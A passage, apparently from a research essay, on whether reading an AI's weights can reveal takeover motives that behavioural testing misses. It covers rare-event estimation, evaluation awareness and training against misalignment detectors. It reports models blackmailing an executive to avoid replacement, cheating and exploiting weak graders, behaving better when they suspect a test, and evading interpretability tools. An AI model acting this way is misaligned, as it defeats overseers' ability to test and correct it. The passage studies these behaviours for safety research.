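They instead recommend "severe testing", in which a hypothesis has to pass a test that it would almost certainly fail if it were false. This is a good standard for most questions about AI, and they acknowledge its limitation, that a result from one context doesn't necessarily carry over to another. They welcome this caution and think that researchers should conclude only what their evidence supports. But no safe behavioural test can severely test the hypothesis that an AI would refuse to take over, because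 an AI that misbehaves only when a takeover would succeed will pass every such test.

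## Calculating from the weights compared with testing by sampling

Someone with such an AI's weights could in principle calculate that it would take over, while someone who could only question it might never find out. Mathematicians can state this possible difference exactly, and they have proved that it exists for some specially built programs.

### What owning a program adds

In 2001 the computer scientist Boaz Barak and colleagues studied obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that people can run it but learn nothing more from its code than they could by running it. They proved that no method achieves this for every program. Their proof uses a family of functions, each with a hidden yes-or-no property. Anyone who has any program for one of these functions, however scrambled, can quickly work out the property. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs can hardly do better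 than guess in any practical amount of time. (This assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse.)

In a simplified version, a program contains two random passwords, each a hundred digits long. If someone enters the first password, it returns the second. It also accepts other programs as inputs, and if one of them returns the second password when given the first, it reveals the hidden property. It returns zero for everything else. Someone who has the program's code can learn the property by giving the program its own code as input. Someone who can only test inputs would have to guess a password, and a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

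The owner learns the secret without understanding the program at all. A questioner with unlimited time would also learn it by trying every password, so the theorem is about what people can find out in a practical amount of time. But Moore's theorem about finite tests holds however much time the tester has.

Barak and colleagues designed their functions to have this gap. Their theorem shows that someone who has a program's code can learn a fact about what the program does that no practical amount of testing would reveal. It doesn't show that an AI's motives are a property of this kind, and a motive might be as hard to extract from the weights as from behaviour.

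There are also limits on what an owner can work out. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem concerns programs that may run forever. A neural network computes each output in a fixed number of steps, so its owner could in principle try every input, but there are far too many, and nobody knows a shortcut that is fast for every network. Cryptographers have also found ways, under plausible assumptions, to scramble code so that nobody can practically tell which of two programs with the same length and behaviour was scrambled.

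None of these results settles how much the owner of an ordinary trained network could learn from its weights. Researchers have studied this mainly for rare behaviour, because the limits of testing are easy to measure there.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an AI passes 10,000 independent tests, and the situations it meets in use are like those in the tests. If its chance of failing is *p* each time, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000:

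(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

So the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. To lower the limit to one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests without a failure.

Neither assumption holds for takeover options. If an AI passes every test for the same reason, such as a policy of waiting for a better chance, the tests aren't independent, and 10,000 of them may provide little more evidence than one. The test situations also differ from those in use because testers leave takeover options out, so the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies only to the kinds of situation they tested. Failures in use might also happen at the same time, since thousands of copies of the same AI would probably make the same choice given the same opportunity.

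### Calculating a probability

The toy network from the beginning computes *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) and outputs 3*h*. Suppose *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and any output above 30 would be a disaster. The output exceeds 30 only if *h* exceeds 10, which requires *x* to exceed 5.5. The probability of that is about 1 in 50 million. Someone who ran the network 10,000 times would almost certainly see no disaster and could conclude only that the rate was below 3 in 10,000.

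The calculation depends on knowing how *x* varies. If the mean of *x* moved to 5, disasters would occur 31% of the time. Someone who had worked out that disasters occur when *x* > 5.5 could update the estimate immediately, but someone relying on the tests would have to run them again.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit group, is trying to do something similar for large networks. It set out its programme in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). In one example, an AI causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If people can tell from the AI's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply:

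10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring the three rates would take about three million runs, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the second and third always held when the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

A better account of the structure can correct such mistakes. Take the formula "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃)", where each variable is independently true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so someone who treats the brackets as independent gets 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because *x*₂ appears in both. With an explanation that includes this fact, we can estimate the probability correctly without trying any inputs.

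The group calls such estimates mechanistic. They are deduced from the network's structure, while sampling is inductive. Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits as input, and the only available account of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100 divided by the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the account of the structure implies that the untried inputs resemble the tried ones. In this case sampling would probably be right. If the output is always 1, the group expects there to be a short explanation of why, which a mechanistic method would need to reach the right answer.

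According to the group's matching sampling principle, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation of the network. With the computing time of *N* runs, its squared error should satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output)/*N*

The explanation can be at most about as long as the network's parameters. To keep the explanation from just containing the answer, the method must answer a randomly chosen question about the network, and the inequality must hold on average over those questions.

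A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. A method would count as giving mechanistic understanding if it could be used to predict by deduction at least as well as other methods could by sampling. This would partly supply the articulation Carlsmith said he lacked. However, the principle requires the method to be "mechanistic", a word the Alignment Research Center has not formally defined. Its rough guide is that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling.

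A method that only matched sampling would not be able to predict a takeover either, because sampling is useless for events that rare. The group hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling would do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

### Rare outputs in small language models

In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods of estimating how often a language model would choose a particular fragment of text next. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and gave them random text of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They picked fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running each model more than four billion times on each kind of text. Each method could use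 only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare output, then correct for having searched. Suppose such an input normally comes up once in a million runs, but the search makes it come up half the time. Each occurrence then counts as

0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002

instead of 1. Averaging over all the runs gives one in a million, as it should.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations without needing to find such an input. The better one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This produces over four billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, and the method counts how many of the artificial ones would produce the rare output.

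The methods that searched for inputs were the most accurate, followed by splitting and recombining activations. Fitting something like a bell curve was the least accurate, and hardly better than always giving the same answer. This favours testing over calculation, at least for these small models, although the searches also needed white-box access because they used gradients to choose inputs.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that can estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. They describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but anyone can estimate that hash's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. An AI that behaves well only in training might also behave dangerously only on inputs that no search would find.

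*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later found that searches for the rarest outputs often find nothing and give an estimate of zero, while recombining activations tends to give estimates that are too high. Two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent, so some combinations may be ones the model would never produce.

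Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the rare event's probability in stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for nine thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a billion, and no single stage requires finding anything very rare. On the same small models, their method was often more accurate than recombining activations when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombining could do better because it errs on the high side, so someone checking for catastrophes might prefer it. Both methods use a simplified description of how activations vary, so their estimates depend on how accurate that description is for atypical activations.

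### Networks that have learned nothing

The Alignment Research Center then turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights, as they are before training. Its method starts with how the inputs vary and works out, layer by layer, how the activations vary, without running any input through the network. The simplest version tracks only averages and an overall measure of spread. More accurate versions add the correlations between pairs of activations, and then statistics for three or four activations at a time, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

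For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets across seven orders of magnitude. Some reached the same accuracy as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than always guessing zero.

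The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed versions did worse than sampling. In 2026 AIcrowd, which hosts programming contests, and the Alignment Research Center offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, giving random networks of this size as the example. Contestants could use any method, including sampling.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic methods for several other problems, such as estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula. These problems also involve random rather than learned structures. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work so far to the first step of a proof by induction. In the next step, the method would have to adjust as each round of training changed the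 network, because training can make a few complicated statistics important that were negligible before. The group suspects that the method will need extra information about which statistics to track.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how this could eventually make an AI safer. Developers would detect structure as it formed during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the AI to lower that estimate, all without needing an example of the failure.

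Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had also conjectured that a mechanistic method could always do strictly better than sampling, by a margin that grows slowly with the amount of computation. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found methods that achieve this for several problems. But in December 2026 they also reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The weaker principle, that a mechanistic method can always at least match sampling, is still a conjecture.

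In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano, the group's executive director, describes two assumptions behind the programme. He thinks it very likely that everything a trained network does has an explanation of the kind mathematicians and physicists find for other surprising results. He gives less than even odds to the riskier assumption, that finding these explanations won't be much harder than training the network was. He gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He writes that he can currently measure how often the model GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of mathematics problem, but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

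### Forecasting failures from near misses

Behavioural researchers can also estimate the risk of failures they have never seen. Because a model's output is partly random, a request that it almost always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability. They measure it by repeating the request many times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

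They then look at how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of requests. If *p* is the elicitation probability, they convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

For many kinds of behaviour, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it. For example, suppose each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves the number of zeros in the odds:

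| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably see no failures, but the trend would still show that serious trouble was likely at 100,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues tried this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their sample sizes, their method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

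They also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions in various scenarios. In the samples they used for forecasting, no set of instructions made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action. Their forecasts of how often this would happen in the larger set were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

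So testers can learn more from 10,000 tests without a failure than the simple arithmetic suggests, if they measure how close the AI came to failing. But these forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and the new requests always came from the same source as the old ones, so the forecasts were not tested on different kinds of request. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

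The method depends on near misses, where the AI comes detectably close to misbehaving. If an AI's reluctance to seize power weakens gradually as the potential gain grows, testers might see a trend in safe cases. An AI that first checks whether a takeover would succeed may produce no trend, just as entering wrong passwords into Barak's program doesn't show how close they are to the right one.

### From a probability to a motive

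In some cases, better tools won't close the gap between calculating from the weights and sampling. There will always be too many possible texts to try, and a rare condition can have no visible effect in any sample testers could practically collect, even though the weights contain it. In this sense the two methods differ in principle, although both are used to find the same facts. For trained networks, though, the difference so far is only in what the two kinds of evidence contain, because nobody yet knows whether people can extract the answer from a large model's weights with a practical amount of work.

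Even a perfect calculation of a takeover's probability would require a description of the situations to include. Nobody can write down a formula for the situations in which an AI could seize power. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every input the AI might meet in use at least some tiny probability. This could cover inputs that testers can't produce, including the factors of RSA-2048. The result would be hard to interpret, however, because

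P(takeover) = P(takeover option) × P(AI takes it, given the option)

Suppose the calculation gives a takeover probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If real takeover options make up 10⁻⁴⁰ of the distribution, the AI takes every one. If they make up 10⁻³⁰, it takes one in ten billion. Developers would need to know both the takeover probability and the share of real takeover options very accurately, or restrict the calculation to those options.

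They would also need a precise test for what counts as a takeover. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector built from other AI models that check the AI's output for anything catastrophic. It acknowledges that a more capable AI might fool this detector and hopes to solve this separately by flagging cases where the detector judges an output safe for an unusual reason.

If all this worked, it would give a probability without yet identifying a motive. The Alignment Research Center expects that the explanation behind the estimate could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation, and the people running it might never learn what the AI wants. This is nearly the opposite of Carlsmith's "blargle fjork" case, where people have a true report of the goal but can't predict anything from it.

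The developers could study the AI's motives by asking for estimates in many situations, varying the size of the prize, the chance of success and the harm. They would then infer the motives from the pattern, as behavioural scientists do, except that their data would include situations too dangerous to test. An interpretationist could accept this as a complete answer, though a representationalist would still ask about the inner state behind the pattern.

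The developers might not mind, since they mainly want to know whether the AI would take over. But knowing the motive could still help them after the next round of training. They would have to recalculate every probability for the changed network, while a known motive might give them some idea of what to expect.

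## Models that recognise when they are being tested

Estimates of how an AI will act usually assume that the AI isn't trying to influence them. A scheming AI breaks that assumption because it chooses the behaviour that testers use as evidence. It has less direct control over its weights and activations. If this makes internal evidence harder to fake, mechanistic understanding has an advantage that no amount of extra behavioural testing could remove. This is probably the most important of the proposed differences for safety.

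### When the subject wants a particular result

Carlsmith contrasts advanced AI with nuclear reactors, which may fail in ways their designers didn't foresee but don't run smoothly during inspections in order to fail later. Psychologists face a mild version of this problem. People act differently when they know what an experiment is about, so psychologists often hide its purpose. AI developers could try the same thing, but a model may be better at recognising tests than they are at disguising them.

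Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a similar problem. In 2015 US regulators announced that the company had sold cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have given the same clean result. Engineers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and researchers later found the responsible code in the cars' software. For an AI, the equivalent of the road test would be to give it a real opportunity to take over, which cannot be done safely.

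Developers who hold out some groups of football fans and then test the AI on them, as in Carlsmith's example, are assuming that the AI isn't trying to mislead them. Their inference weakens if the AI knows which situations they can test and wants to reach the ones they can't. Good behaviour is no evidence against an AI being a perfect schemer, which is why a million passed tests did not change the 5% estimate in the earlier example.

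A real schemer would make mistakes. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. When it takes a test for reality, it misbehaves with probability *q*. If the tests are independent, then

P(it passes all *n* tests) = (1 − (1 − *r*)*q*)ⁿ

Suppose an AI passes every test it recognises as a test and has a 20% chance of failing each one it doesn't. If it recognises half of all tests, it has only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 of them. If it recognises 99%, the chance is about 90%. Getting better at recognising tests can therefore remove most of a set of tests' value, even though the AI's motives haven't changed. These figures assume that the tests are independent, and real tests are less so.

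### What models do when they suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, whether or not the model mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported how this recognition related to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers had written the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement. When they removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, none of the 16 models they tested blackmailed anyone.

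In one version, the researchers told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and that it should consider which before acting. Over 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 stated that the situation was real in 107, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. It stated that it was in a test in 324 runs, and blackmailed the executive in only 6.5% of those. In the other 69 runs, it didn't commit to either view.

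The researchers didn't decide which runs the model would take for real, so the difference has at least two possible explanations. The more obvious one is that the model behaves better when it thinks it is in a test, which would mean that tests underestimate how badly it would behave in reality. The other is that reasoning already heading towards blackmail was more likely to end in the conclusion that the situation was real. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its action. Even the 55.1% is well below the 86% and 96% that the same model reached in two versions without the notice, so raising the question may itself have made the model more careful.

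It is better for researchers to control what they tell the model about the test. In November 2026, peralice ran a quick experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, that gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Some prompts began with an added line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

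Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model across peralice's whole set of tests. But it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task with a weak grader. peralice suspected that the model lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and had improved only on certain recognisable traps. This is far from certain, because the main figures come from a single task and a couple of days' work.

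Results from OpenAI seem at first to contradict this. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did *worse* in safety tests than when they faced similar decisions in real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A correct description of the test's purpose improved its performance, and a wrong one worsened it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

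The two results are consistent if the model's behaviour depends on its guess about what the testers are looking for. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned both a test and the fact that it measured behaviour. A model that does badly because it misunderstands a test isn't scheming, and its real conduct may be better than its score. But whether or not the model is scheming, a forecaster has a problem, because the test partly measures how well the model guesses the test's purpose.

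Bad behaviour in a test is worth taking seriously even if the model thought nothing was real, so evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often justified attacking people by concluding, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. An AI prepared to reason like this could do so in a real situation too. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment.

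Newer models very often consider that they might be being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show how often the model was sure of this or changed its behaviour. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to mention a suspected test, but encourage it to act as if the consequences may be real. At this rate, though, testers have almost no unsuspicious runs to compare with the suspicious ones.

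Developers have already discounted some of their own results because models may have recognised the tests. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it left out the full results of its blackmail tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them. Anthropic expected the model to be aware of the test even in runs where the model didn't say so. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 independently, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has since described substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Either better motives or familiarity with a famous scenario could explain that progress.

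Testers can respond by making tests more realistic or by studying real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, lists monitoring during deployment and simulations of deployment alongside fixed tests. Neither approach can safely test what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to take over.

### Suppressing the recognition from inside

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examine both whether models can distinguish tests from deployment and whether they tend to do so. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for this recognition in its activations and try to remove it.

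Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and covered evaluation awareness in its report on the model's testing, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the researchers found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. The same features became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, which suggested that it was representing something artificial about the scenario.

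The researchers then steered the model away from these features. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they also used directions obtained by contrasting statements that a scenario was fiction with statements that it was real. The model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

This experiment combines the two kinds of evidence. Ordinary tests showed good behaviour, but not how much of it depended on the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The features alone couldn't settle this, because they showed only that the model represented something about tests, not what it would have done without that representation. The developers want to know how the model behaves when it isn't suspicious. If they can't write a scenario that avoids suspicion, they can try to reduce the suspicion directly and observe the model's behaviour. This gives them behavioural evidence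 that they could get only by intervening on the internals.

If the technique became much more powerful, it might even provide the data that safe tests leave out. Carlsmith imagines researchers making an AI believe it has a real takeover option when it doesn't, by altering its picture of the world instead of building an elaborate fake world. They could then safely observe its response. He also mentions a much cruder method, adding random noise to a model's weights or activations, which might reveal tendencies the model was hiding. His doubts about relying on staged takeover options apply to these methods too.

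Even the existing experiment is hard to interpret, because the steering may have removed more than awareness. A feature that responds to AI safety might also help a well-meaning model notice that an action is dangerous. If so, suppressing it would make a trustworthy model careless, and the extra misbehaviour would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Researchers can check for this by steering with random directions of the same strength, and by looking for side effects on tasks where suspecting a test makes no difference. The steering may also remove too little awareness. If the model also recognises tests in a way that the researchers haven't found, it may keep behaving well for that reason after they have suppressed every feature they know about.

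Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people are more likely to believe an AI is misaligned if they can see it do something wrong. An internal method that brings out bad behaviour could therefore persuade people whom a reading of activations would not. But the paper also warns that researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned if they push hard enough. Researchers could calibrate the method on models whose behaviour is already known. For example, Hua and colleagues have trained model organisms that act differently under evaluation, so researchers could check whether suppression brings back the behaviour these models show elsewhere.

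In its later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that it mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. But the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest, so a model can recognise a test without acting very differently.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness made a difference. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that reached this score:

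| Model | Transcripts in which readings tied awareness to a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from different tests than the 96% and measure something narrower, so the two don't conflict. The figures also depend on tools that sometimes produce false details. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. A suppression experiment could help provide one.

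### Tools that a model or its training could defeat

Apollo Research (2026) expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models will be better at concealing it. That would strengthen the case for using internal evidence, but only if that evidence stayed reliable. It might not, because training and the model's own reasoning both affect its activations, even though the model doesn't choose them one by one.

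Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, separated these two influences in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). One is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Suppose a tool detects that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers train the model until the tool no longer detects this. If the tool is "robust to training", the model has stopped caring about gold coins; otherwise, it may still care about them in a form the tool misses. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours any small change that improves the score, and hiding a motive from the tool may take a smaller change than removing it.

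The other influence is a deceptive model, by which Hubinger means one that understands its training well enough to play along with it. Such a model might try to mislead the tool even if nobody had trained on the tool's output. Together, the two distinctions give four cases:

| | The model isn't trying to evade the tool | The model is trying to evade the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only look at the tool's output | The tool has to cope with ordinary errors | The tool has to withstand the model |
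| Developers also train on the tool's output | The tool has to withstand gradient descent | The tool has to withstand both |

Hubinger also distinguishes understanding part of a model from establishing that nothing in it has a certain property. The second is far harder, and developers would need it to rule out a hidden motive. The most demanding goal would be tools that can do this for any model, including a deceptive one, and keep working when developers use them in training. In 2022 Hubinger knew of essentially no progress on tools that are robust to training, even for understanding part of a model.

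Hubinger expects a deceptive model to be a harder adversary than gradient descent. Gradient descent works by simple local steps that researchers might learn to follow, whereas a deceptive model could be at least as intelligent as a person. Gradient descent does have some advantages, since it acts directly on the weights and training uses far more computation than running the finished model. Hubinger compares the deceptive model with someone taking a lie-detector test, who may learn to mislead the machine by thinking differently, without knowing anything about individual neurons. The comparison is inexact, because researchers can see much more of a network than of a brain, and a model may have more control over its thinking than a person does. Experiments are needed to find out how much control models have.

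A tool that works only on models that aren't trying to deceive it can't establish that a given model is one of them. Hubinger suggests that developers look for something that must develop before deception can, such as planning far ahead, and prevent it from developing. They would then never need to catch a skilled deceiver. But the method fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor they are checking for.

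### Training on a detector and checking with it

When developers find signs of scheming, how they use their detector to remove it affects how far they can trust the detector afterwards. They can train the model until the detector no longer flags scheming. Or they can keep the detector out of training, use it only to check the finished model, and start again with a different method if the model fails. Carlsmith accepts that either approach can select models that hide their scheming, but thinks training on the detector is much more likely to do so, and sooner.

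*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) shows why with an example. Suppose developers have many ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one with the motives they intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Among 1,000 AIs, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developers discard every AI that fails and try another idea, the one they keep has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of the AIs pass, they would need between five and six attempts on average.

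Now suppose that they train on the test instead, and that a small change to the weights is enough to make any AI pass. The misaligned AIs will then probably learn to pass without becoming aligned. All 1,000 pass, and each still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The test was equally accurate at the start in both cases, but after training on it, a pass is no longer evidence of alignment.

MacDermott also compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing which sentence he will ask about, so anyone can look up the translation beforehand. Alice will probably find a French speaker, but Bob will probably just give the money to whoever walked past the poster first.

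The benefit of checking depends on how good the detector is and how often the training ideas work. If only 1% of AIs are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The ideas may also succeed or fail together. If alignment is so difficult that none of them works, developers who keep trying until an AI passes will end up with a misaligned one. Researchers also use the results of each check to choose what to try next, so a detector gradually influences the models even if nobody trains on it. MacDermott accepts this, but notes that in ordinary machine learning it causes much less trouble than training on the test does.

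Some researchers think the contrast is too sharp. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of alignment, and argues that some measures are more useful in training and others more useful held in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures can help produce the behaviour people want, and gives as evidence that current language models seem fairly well aligned in some important ways. It also cites a study by the research organisation FAR, which reports that training with lie detectors can lead to either honesty or evasion. Training on a detector therefore doesn't always ruin it. The result depends on whether the model can more easily become honest or become undetectable.

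All of this also applies to detectors that use behaviour. Carlsmith says in a footnote that it isn't clear why detectors that read internals should differ here. When people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like, the developers are already training on a behavioural detector of misalignment. That is one reason why good behaviour is such weak evidence about motives. If developers trained as heavily on readings of a model's internals, a reading that showed no misalignment could become equally weak evidence. How much better internal evidence resists deception than behavioural evidence therefore depends largely on what developers have trained on, and on how much control the model has over its own activations.

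However an AI is trained, its weights still contain evidence about what it would do that its test record may lack. An AI that would seize a real chance of power must differ internally from one that would always refuse, even if their test records are identical. More training may move the mechanism responsible, or put it in a form that no existing tool recognises, but can't remove it without changing what the AI would do. There is no guarantee, though, that anyone will be able to find it.

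## Experiments that compare internal and behavioural evidence

Researchers can't be sure they could find a mechanism for seizing power inside an AI, but they can test their methods on questions whose answers someone already knows or can safely check. Since 2025, they have applied both internal and behavioural methods to the same question in several such cases.

### Networks that agree on familiar inputs

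A small experiment with brackets comes close to the structure of the takeover problem. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of opening and closing brackets. Two rules fitted all the training examples. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*, the rules accept a string when

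counting rule: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting rule: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree about "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but includes a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket to match. No string like that appeared in training. Each trained network was at least 99% accurate on the kinds of strings it had seen in training, so its answers there couldn't show which rule it had learned.

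The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the counting rule does, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule does. Most of the others fell in between. Eighteen accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on.

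The researchers tried to predict which rule a network would follow by examining its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. In some networks, a head distinguished the points where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the points where they didn't. A network that only compares the totals has no obvious use for this information. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because about a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings lacked one. In a second experiment, 79 networks learned to turn statements into questions. Of the networks with a comparable head, 76% followed the more grammatical of two possible rules, and 85% of the networks that followed that rule had such a head.

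Internal evidence gathered only on familiar inputs predicted how the networks behaved on unfamiliar ones, while the networks' accuracy on familiar inputs did not. People who hope to read an AI's motives would want this result, although a rule about brackets is much simpler than a motive.

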